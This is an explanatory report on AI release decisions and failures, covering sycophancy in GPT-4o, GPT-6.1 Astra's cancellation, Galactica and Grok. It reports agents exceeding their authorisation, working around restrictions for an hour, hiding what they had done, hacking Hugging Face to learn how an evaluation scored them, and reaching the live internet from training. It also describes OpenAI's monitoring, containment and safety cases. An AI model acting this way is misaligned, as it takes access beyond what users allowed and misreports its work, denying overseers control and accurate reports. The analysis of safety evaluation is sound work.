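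Lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco the same day and expected them to join the coordinated cases. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Even if OpenAI did cut its testing short, the families may struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented a particular death. The cases could still reveal a lot about the testing, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents it would not otherwise publish.

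### The argument for learning from real use

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems step by step and correcting problems as they appear. In remarks that the Raines' lawyers quote, Altman argued at a TED conference in April 2025 that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

The argument for gradual release is that a developer can test only for problems it has thought of, while the public will use a model in ways nobody planned. In its May account, for example, OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. If releases come in small steps, each mistake should be small and easy to correct. A company that kept its models private until its tests were perfect might instead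 release a far more powerful system after learning very little about how people would use it.

The April update supports part of this. OpenAI's tests missed the fault, and real use exposed it within three days. Waiting another month and running the same tests would not have revealed it.

But sycophancy can be detected before a model is released. Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 models using prewritten prompts, and OpenAI could have done something similar before the launch. It missed the problem because its tests didn't include one for sycophancy.

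After the small A/B test, OpenAI released the update to everyone within two days. It had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, so most users had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT had become less honest with them. Any harm from the update fell on people who had not agreed to test it. Restoring the old model could not undo any decisions they had made on the new one's advice.

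Finding faults through use also works badly when users enjoy the fault. A person given a wrong train time will complain, but a person told they were right all along in a family quarrel probably won't. The April update was flattering enough for people to notice, but milder sycophancy can go uncorrected for years because users give it good feedback.

Volunteer testing is fairer because participants know they are trying something unfinished. However, people who sign up to test software may not resemble the lonely or unwell users most at risk, so volunteer testing can't replace tests designed with those users in mind.

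A slower rollout would have kept most of the benefit of real use while exposing far fewer people to the update. If OpenAI had given it to 1% of its users for the same few days, about 5 million people would have been exposed instead of up to 500 million. Even if only one in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 500 complaints, enough to reveal the problem if somebody read them instead of just counting the thumbs-up ratings.

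## GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026: a release cancelled because the model exceeded its instructions

In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. By September 2026, it was testing how its models behave while working on a user's behalf, and the results of two of those tests stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the model on 28 September, before its planned October release, as Cross reported in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (2026).

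Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations, one testing whether a model stays within what the user has authorised and the other whether it truthfully reports what it has done. OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

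GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks. At its launch, OpenAI had called it the most intelligent and aligned model in the world (Campbell, 2026). GPT-6.1 was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which is where both failures matter most.

### What the two failures look like

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could already work across websites, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. An agent like this can often access far more than its task requires.

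Suppose a user asks an agent to add up last year's invoices from one folder, but three are missing. The user is logged in to an email account with old messages that link to the supplier's billing site.

| What the agent does about the missing invoices | What it tells the user | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | Three invoices are missing | None |
| Guesses the amounts | The total covers every invoice | False report |
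| Resets the password on the billing site and downloads them | Exactly what it did | Exceeded its scope |
| Resets the password on the billing site and downloads them | All the invoices were in the folder | Both |

If the agent admits that it reset the password, the user can object and give a narrower instruction next time. If it hides the reset, the user has no reason to do either. The agent that guesses the amounts stays in the folder, but the user might file a tax return with invented figures.

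Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, likewise said that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do whatever might help. His comment appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of scientists' comments from the day after the cancellation.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises an interview that Jain gave to The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignment without asking. It also tried to hide what it had and hadn't done.

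Other OpenAI agents had exceeded their instructions that summer while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the known incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information, but OpenAI still warned the agencies.

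Testing whether an agent exceeds its instructions is hard because users rarely spell out everything they allow. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight expects it to enter a card number, and an agent that asked permission for every click would be of little use. Test designers have to decide what a reasonable user would have implicitly allowed, and a model's measured failure rate depends partly on that decision.

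### Why persistence can make both worse

An agent that gives up at the first obstacle rarely oversteps its restrictions. OpenAI describes a step that earlier models abandoned because their restrictions blocked it. A newer model, built for long tasks, kept trying for an hour until it found a way around the restriction.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping at each step, independently. Over a task of n steps, the chance that it oversteps at least once is

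1 − 0.999^n

The risk that the agent oversteps at least once is about 2% over 20 steps and 86% over 2,000. To keep the risk at 2% for the longer task, the agent could overstep only about once in 100,000 steps, so a task a hundred times longer requires an overstep rate about a hundred times lower.

GPT-6.1 might therefore have done worse than its predecessor because it kept working for longer, even if it was no more reckless at each step. It might also have been more reckless. The total failure rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

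Many safeguards check one action at a time and block it or ask the user to approve it. OpenAI argues that this no longer works well for tasks that run for hours or days. In the invoice example, opening an email, following a link and downloading a file may each look harmless, and only the whole sequence shows that the agent has entered an account it had no permission to use.

Honest reporting also matters more as tasks get longer, because a user can watch an agent take 20 steps but will probably read only the agent's summary of a task that takes 2,000 steps.

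A persistent agent can also find more of the permitted ways to finish a task, so persistence isn't a fault in itself. A good test would therefore include tasks where every permitted way fails, to see whether the model stops and reports that it couldn't finish.

OpenAI has not explained why GPT-6.1 was more deceptive. One possible cause resembles what went wrong with GPT-4o. If training grades only a model's final report, a false claim of success can earn the same reward as real success. In August, OpenAI announced that it was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and less likely to exploit weak grading. GPT-6.1 failed six weeks later, so those methods either had not had time to work or were not enough.

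### Why public release can be the wrong checkpoint

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 before it reached customers, but earlier models had already harmed an outside company without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, although nobody had told them to target it. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than stealing the answers.

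OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running the agents with reduced safeguards to fully test the risk they posed. Because the evaluation was itself a safety test, a rule that only requires testing before release would not have prevented the incident. California later sued OpenAI over the incident, and the European Commission scrutinized the company over it.

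METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned of this kind of problem in January 2025. It argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so testing before release suits it less well than products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them.

Someone may steal the model. A company can end public access or staff use to remove the risks they carry, but once it has trained a model, a thief can take the weights. Testing the model's behaviour does little to reduce this risk.

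Employees may also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. If staff start using it months before the release tests, those tests can't prevent misuse in the meantime. METR adds that the public probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use such a system.

Finally, the model may pursue unintended goals. During training or internal use, it might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or persuade people to help it. The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest evidence for this part of the argument, because during testing the agents caused harm that their developer had not intended.

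METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where developers must take strong security measures long before deployment. It recommends that companies forecast their next models' abilities and avoid building any model they can't handle safely. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely. They should also secure the weights, monitor internal use, tell the public how they make these decisions and protect whistleblowers better.

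By this reasoning, cancelling GPT-6.1's release solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI had already trained the model and tested it with tools. It is unclear from Gangwar's account whether the outside services in those tests were real or simulated. If they were real, the model had acted without permission on other people's systems before anyone decided whether to release it.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from 2026, warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a model by using it, so if a company keeps building with a model that nobody else can try, the public's understanding may fall further behind what the company can do.

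Tests before release are still necessary. METR calls them "likely a necessary measure" because they can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of weapons. Release also greatly increases the number of people a fault can reach. An agent that exceeds its instructions once in 10,000 tasks would do so about ten times in 100,000 internal tasks, but 10,000 times in 100 million tasks for customers.

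### Two pauses and earlier checks

OpenAI started moving its checks earlier after the Hugging Face break-in. It immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. This halt was separate from the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August.

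The company also expanded its monitoring. Before the break-in, it had focused on internal use of frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskiest. Under the new system, detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the alert concerns a serious security breach, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

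A second failure followed on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 during the pause, when a launch would have been awkward even if the model had passed its tests.

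OpenAI's safety case for the training run relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had put the chance of the model getting online at 1% and the chance of the monitors missing it at 10%. If the two were independent, the chance of an undetected escape would be 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. Once the model can get online whenever it tries, that chance rises to 10%, a hundred times higher, with the same monitors.

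Because OpenAI had written down the assumptions in its safety case, it could see which one had failed and what to repair. But the safety case did not reveal the gap before the agent found it.

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment, while full safety cases remain an aim.

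*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. A safety case for training has to cover a model whose abilities are still changing, so an argument that was sound at the start of a run may not hold by the end.

By November, OpenAI had divided its safeguards into three stages, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. In research, the main aim is to contain the model, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches it closely. After public release, the company also has to deal with misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before public release.

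A central system can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice that the model is misbehaving and decide to stop it. If the monitors take half an hour to raise an alert and staff take another half hour to assess it, a faster stop would save little time, and quicker detection would probably help more.

The stage reviews address much of METR's objection, since OpenAI no longer waits until public release to make its first formal check. But they can't catch a model that misbehaves during training, before its first review. Until that review, OpenAI has to rely on containment and monitoring, and containment failed in both July and September.

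### Faulty brakes, oversight and regulation

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the cancellation. Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, so an AI agent should not be held to a lower standard.

The comparison works well for a known and serious fault, but less well for deciding how much failure is acceptable. No agent will judge its permissions correctly every time, just as no brake is perfectly reliable, so someone has to decide how often and how badly an agent may fail. Engineers can give a failure rate for brakes, but Baronchelli acknowledged that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. The comparison also leaves out METR's concern, because a car with bad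 brakes endangers hardly anyone while it is still in the factory.

Baronchelli also pointed out that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, and that the size of the group can affect how they behave. If agents increasingly work in large teams, one agent's failure to respect a boundary could spread to the others and become harder for people to notice or stop.

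Barez welcomed the cancellation but said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He called for independent oversight and a way for outsiders to find out how the company had decided. He also worried that AI companies might capture the evaluators and shape regulation for their own benefit.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They can publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This should make it harder for the company to hide a bad result. The arrangement only partly meets Barez's demand, because OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment and its leadership still decides on releases.

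The scientists disagreed about whether companies should slow down. Baronchelli wanted them to slow deployment when they had not dealt with such risks, but to continue the research needed to understand those risks. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was irrelevant, and that the more AI companies talk about it, the less changes. He wanted governments to set clear, enforceable rules.

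Newman-Griffis has a good point about voluntary restraint, since OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 if its leadership had judged the results differently. But a regulator would still need a workable test and a pass mark, which it would have to get from companies or develop itself. A pause can prevent harm before any such law is in place.

President Trump rejected both approaches. Condon reports that after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. This geopolitical form of the capability-first argument is a weaker objection to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 than to a long national slowdown, because OpenAI gave up one release and went on to develop others.

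### What OpenAI left unpublished, and GPT-6.2

OpenAI named the two areas where GPT-6.1 had failed, but it did not publish the model's scores, the tasks or the pass mark. Barez noted that the company had not even explained publicly what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

OpenAI has not said which tests GPT-6.1 failed, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some idea of what such tests involve. One group checks whether the model obeys restrictions, including whether it respects warnings. Another checks whether it avoids deceiving users, including in coding and when a search tool is broken. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

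The missing scores matter because "worse than its predecessor" could describe a small change or a very large one. Suppose GPT-6 Astra overstepped in 20 of 1,000 test runs. An increase to 30 for GPT-6.1 could easily be chance, while an increase to 200 would be a serious decline. Cancelling the release could be reasonable in either case, but outsiders would draw very different conclusions about OpenAI's safety training.

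It is also unclear what standard GPT-6.1 had to meet. Jain compared it with its predecessor, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that it fell short of safety standards. Requiring each model to be at least as safe as the last one prevents a gradual decline in safety, but allows any faults the last one had. A fixed standard avoids this, though it may need to become stricter as agents take on longer tasks and gain access to more accounts.

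OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical risks. None of these ratings measures whether the model stays within its instructions or reports its actions honestly.

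OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which, judging by its name, concerns whether a model is honest about obstacles it runs into. That is close to the second of GPT-6.1's failures. But a good score would not be enough to show that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not fix the cause, and that developers need evidence from outside those tests. For GPT-6.2, the best evidence would come from tasks that OpenAI had not used in training, preferably written by outside assessors.

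OpenAI's customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model, depending on when in October the company would have released GPT-6.1.

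## Galactica in 2022: how models repeat and amplify bias and falsehood

In November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, its language model for science. It withdrew the demonstration within three days, after users showed that the model wrote fluent but false papers and prejudiced text. Meta learned of these faults from the public, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it.

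Meta and Papers with Code, a research website Meta owned, had trained Galactica on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. From 15 November, anyone could ask it for a literature review, an encyclopedia article or an answer to a question. Some users asked for nonsense. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) describes an encyclopedia entry on an invented paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) mentions a paper Galactica generated on the benefits of antisemitism.

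Galactica also gave bad answers to questions asked in good faith. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased, although it "sounded right and authoritative". According to VICE's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, Galactica credited real researchers with papers that don't exist. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the technology, judged that 85% of Galactica's article about him was false.

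OpenAI had worried in 2019 that GPT-2 would be used to mass-produce fake news, and Black feared something similar for science. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that he expected Galactica's text to end up in real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot it. He expected other authors to then copy the false citations into their own papers.

### Why Meta released it

Ross Taylor, who led the project, later explained the decision in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). His team of eight wanted to learn what scientists would ask a language model, because those questions would help train later versions. The team put four warnings about false output on the site and assumed people would treat the demonstration as an experiment. Taylor admitted that the team was overstretched and had released the model "without checks".

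Taylor also told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had wanted to be first and knew the public might not be ready. For the demonstration, the team raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations worse.

That explains only some of the false references. In one of Meta's own tests, the model had to supply the missing citation in a passage from a real paper, and the largest version got it right 36.6% of the time.

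Meta had also tested for bias and falsehood, and the technical paper *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model did better than those it was compared with. One test measures how often a model favors the more stereotyped of two sentences, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, a version of GPT-3 scored 67.2%, and Meta's earlier model OPT scored 69.5%. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, Galactica got 26% right and OPT got 21%.

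Galactica therefore looked good in Meta's comparisons with other models, but a score of 26% is a poor basis for a tool that explains science to the public. The paper acknowledged that the score was low and that production systems would need a way to ensure their output was factual.

### LeCun's complaint

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps a driver without replacing one. After the withdrawal, he complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". According to *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), he also linked approvingly to a post that blamed critics for the loss of a "useful and interesting public demo".

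Meta left the model's weights online, so researchers lost less than it might seem, and the withdrawal did little to stop anyone who wanted to fake papers. It mainly protected people who might have trusted the website.

Meta's publicity had given people reason to trust Galactica. On launch day, LeCun posted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Yet in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, called the launch a "low-key release" of a research project and said people had wrongly expected a product.

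The two sides were still arguing in 2024. Naik (2024), in *Who Killed Galactica*, reports LeCun's claim that language models had not hurt scientific publishing and had probably helped it. Black replied that Meta's hype had killed Galactica. Later evidence partly supports both. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted for 2025. Black was right that false references would get past reviewers. But GPTZero found them in only about 1% of the papers, far short of the collapse some critics had predicted.

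### ChatGPT two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Galactica, it stated falsehoods fluently. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Pineau said that Galactica had made up less than other models because of its scientific training data.

OpenAI had been open about the problem in its announcement, and it offered a general chatbot rather than a machine for writing papers. Taylor thought the chat format mattered a lot, and that Meta's reputation after the 2016 US election had hurt Galactica. In his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng also blamed distrust of Meta, but he thought it fair to hold a large company to a higher standard. He supported the research but would have preferred limited-access trials before the public demonstration.

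The different receptions are therefore poor evidence about which model was safer. For its next release, the Llama model in February 2023, Meta made researchers fill in a form to get access, and LeCun gave the abuse over Galactica as the reason. Someone leaked the weights a week later.

### Measuring amplification

A model trained on biased text will usually produce biased text. If a stereotype appears in 10% of the relevant training data and 10% of the model's output, the model repeats it. If it appears in 20% of the output, the model amplifies it. Amplification usually has a broader meaning that includes spreading content to more people. A model that only repeats a stereotype can still spread it to millions of people, and a social network can spread it further.

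Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in the narrow sense. They used a system that labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity they calculated a bias score, here for women:

bias towards women = images labelled with a woman / (images labelled with a woman + images labelled with a man)

They then compared the score for the training data with the score for the system's labels on similar new photographs. Their best-known result was for cooking.

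| Cooking images | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| System's labels | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| System's labels after correction | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The paper's summary describes a disparity that grew from "over 33%" to 68%. Those figures match the gaps between women's and men's shares of cooks, not the share of cooks who were women. The training data had about two women for every man, and the labels had more than five.

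Cooking was an extreme case. Across the activities, bias increased by an average of 5 percentage points, and only 45.75% of them showed any amplification. The average increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities with a bias above 70% towards either sex. In a second task, which used everyday objects instead of activities, the average increase was 3.6 points.

A system can amplify a pattern just by trying to be accurate. Suppose the cook's sex is clear in half of the photographs and impossible to tell in the other half. The labeller gets the clear ones right, so 67% of those labels are women. In the unclear ones its best guess is always a woman, which is right 67% of the time. Its overall share of women is then

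0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5%

This is very close to the real result, although the split between clear and unclear photographs is invented. If the labeller instead guessed a woman in 67% of the unclear cases and a man in the rest, its labels would match the proportions in the training data, but only 56% of those guesses would be right.

Zhao and colleagues' correction changed the system's labels to keep their overall proportions closer to those in the training data. It cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. More than half of the amplification remained, but accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points in both cases.

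### Toxic text and dominant views

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had language models such as GPT-2 continue each one 25 times. An automatic classifier then scored the continuations for toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for roughly half of the harmless openings.

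That may be less bad than it sounds, because one toxic continuation in 25 was enough to count. If each continuation independently had a 2.7% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − 0.973^25, or about 50%. Gehman and colleagues also found that about 4% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic. Documents are much longer than continuations, so comparing the two rates doesn't establish whether GPT-2 amplified toxicity or only repeated it.

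Meta ran a smaller version of this test on Galactica, with 5,000 openings, and found much less toxicity than in other models. But the test poorly predicted what happened in public, where people asked for offensive articles outright.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that training on ever more web text entrenches dominant views, because some people write far more of that text than others. For example, OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. A model trained on such data also preserves the attitudes of the time when people wrote it. If the model's output then ends up on the web, later models will learn from that too.

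Galactica's citations offer a partial test of the claim about scale. Small versions of the model amplified a bias toward popular papers, recommending them more often than real authors cite them. Larger versions came closer to the real citation pattern, though even the largest kept some of the bias.

But a model that copies real citation patterns perfectly would still favour researchers who are already famous. Taylor had worried about a "rich get richer" effect, and Snoswell and Burgess warned that reproducing existing citation habits could reinforce inequality in science. Bender's argument was also mainly about larger collections of text, whereas the Galactica result compares models of different sizes.

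### Bias in more recent models

Developers have since trained their models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, which makes the older tests less useful. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a method borrowed from psychology. The researchers had models match words with names or groups, for example "home" or "work" with a woman's or a man's name, instead of asking for their opinion of a group. Eight models that did well on ordinary bias tests still showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The associations mirrored those in society, so the study is evidence that models repeat bias, but not necessarily that they amplify it.

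*Age and gender distortion in online images and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares online depictions of women and men with the real workforce. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but online pictures tend to show women as younger. ChatGPT also made women younger and less experienced when it wrote CVs, and it scored older men higher when it rated them. These results distort the real world, but much of the distortion was already on the web.

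Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't calculate Zhao and colleagues' measure for these chatbots. Outsiders can compare a model's output with the real world or with another model's output, but they can't tell from that whether training made a bias worse.

### How often chatbots repeat false news

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims that are circulating online. It asks each chatbot about ten claims in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. This gives 30 answers per chatbot and 300 in total.

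| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard found that the rate of false claims had nearly doubled, but much of the increase came from chatbots no longer declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose by about a third. NewsGuard attributed the problem largely to web search, which most chatbots had gained by then and which exposed them to unreliable sites.

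The scores for individual chatbots are less certain. In August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the claims and Inflection's chatbot 57%. That difference is clear, but Claude's 10% is only three answers out of 30, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A third of the questions came from someone trying to spread the claim, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer falsehoods than the average suggests.

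How often chatbots repeat disinformation depends heavily on the questions they are asked. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, 33% of the time. It suspected that the network was publishing millions of articles to influence AI models. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, wrote their own questions for four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of the answers, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Both results can be true because NewsGuard tested claims that the network was already spreading.

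AI assistants also make mistakes on ordinary news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers, but they are well placed to notice when a chatbot misreports their stories.

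These audits describe chatbots of 2025, which developers have since replaced.

### Compared with search engines and people

People spread false stories long before chatbots existed, and search engines help them do it. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened people's biased beliefs about age and gender. The relevant risk is therefore how much harm a chatbot adds compared with a search engine. None of the audits measures this, because none has a control group that looks up the same questions another way.

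In one test, Galactica named the right paper 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool. However, Galactica could also invent a paper and credit it to a real scientist. When a search tool picks the wrong paper, the paper still exists, so the reader can open it and see the mistake.

A page of search results shows several sources, which may disagree, while a chatbot often gives one answer in the same confident tone whether it is right or wrong. This can make falsehoods more convincing, even if they are no more common than in search results. Links to sources reduce this problem, but only for readers who follow them.

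### Whether filtering is censorship

Developers can filter harmful text out of the training data or the output, but filters also remove things they shouldn't. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that Galactica's demonstration, which had a filter, returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The filter therefore blocked legitimate research on those subjects while users were getting the model to write prejudiced papers. Taylor acknowledged that the block list had wrongly caught harmless requests and offended people.

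Filters on training data can have the same effect on a larger scale. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied a widely used collection of web text whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. The filter removed about 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6% of those in white American English. A developer who uses such a list to protect minorities may therefore train a model on less of their writing.

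Correcting bias also means deciding which proportions are right. Zhao and colleagues aimed to match those in the training data, but a developer could instead aim for equal numbers of men and women, or for the proportions in the real world. Each choice reflects a view, which the developer of a widely used model imposes on millions of people. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it showed German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google had tried to make the pictures more diverse but had not excluded cases where that made no sense.

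The objection is strong against word lists and hidden adjustments, but a model without them isn't neutral either, since its training data already favours some people's views. The objection is much weaker against checks on plain facts. Software that looked up each reference before showing it could have removed Galactica's invented papers without blocking any subject or taking sides.

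## Grok in 2025 and 2026: abusive posts and sexualised images on a social network

People had to visit a separate website to use Meta's Galactica. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also works inside X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone on X can tag @Grok in a post, and it replies publicly in the same thread. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for much of a day. From late December, users had it turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and it posted so many that regulators around the world intervened.

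### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Musk wanted Grok to be less "politically correct", and on 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. xAI updated some of the code behind Grok on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Over the following hours, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), and xAI took the chatbot offline 16 hours after the update.

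The company apologised on 12 July. It said the update had accidentally restored old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of these instructions was to "not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct", Landes reports in *xAI Issues Public Apology After Grok's Antisemitic Meltdown*. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

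Musk gave two other explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been too compliant with users, which let them manipulate it. Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

All three explanations could be true. An AI expert told PolitiFact that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, which can be full of conspiracy theories. The expert also said that a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. The timing suggests that the instructions triggered Grok's abusive posts, but restoring better instructions would not remove what Grok had learned from X.

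xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025 Grok had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and made the prompt public, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing the prompt may help outsiders notice a bad instruction, but it doesn't stop anyone at the company from adding one.

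### Undressing people in photographs

In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy" mode for adult content to Grok's website. During December, more and more users on X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. On 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

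Requests then surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

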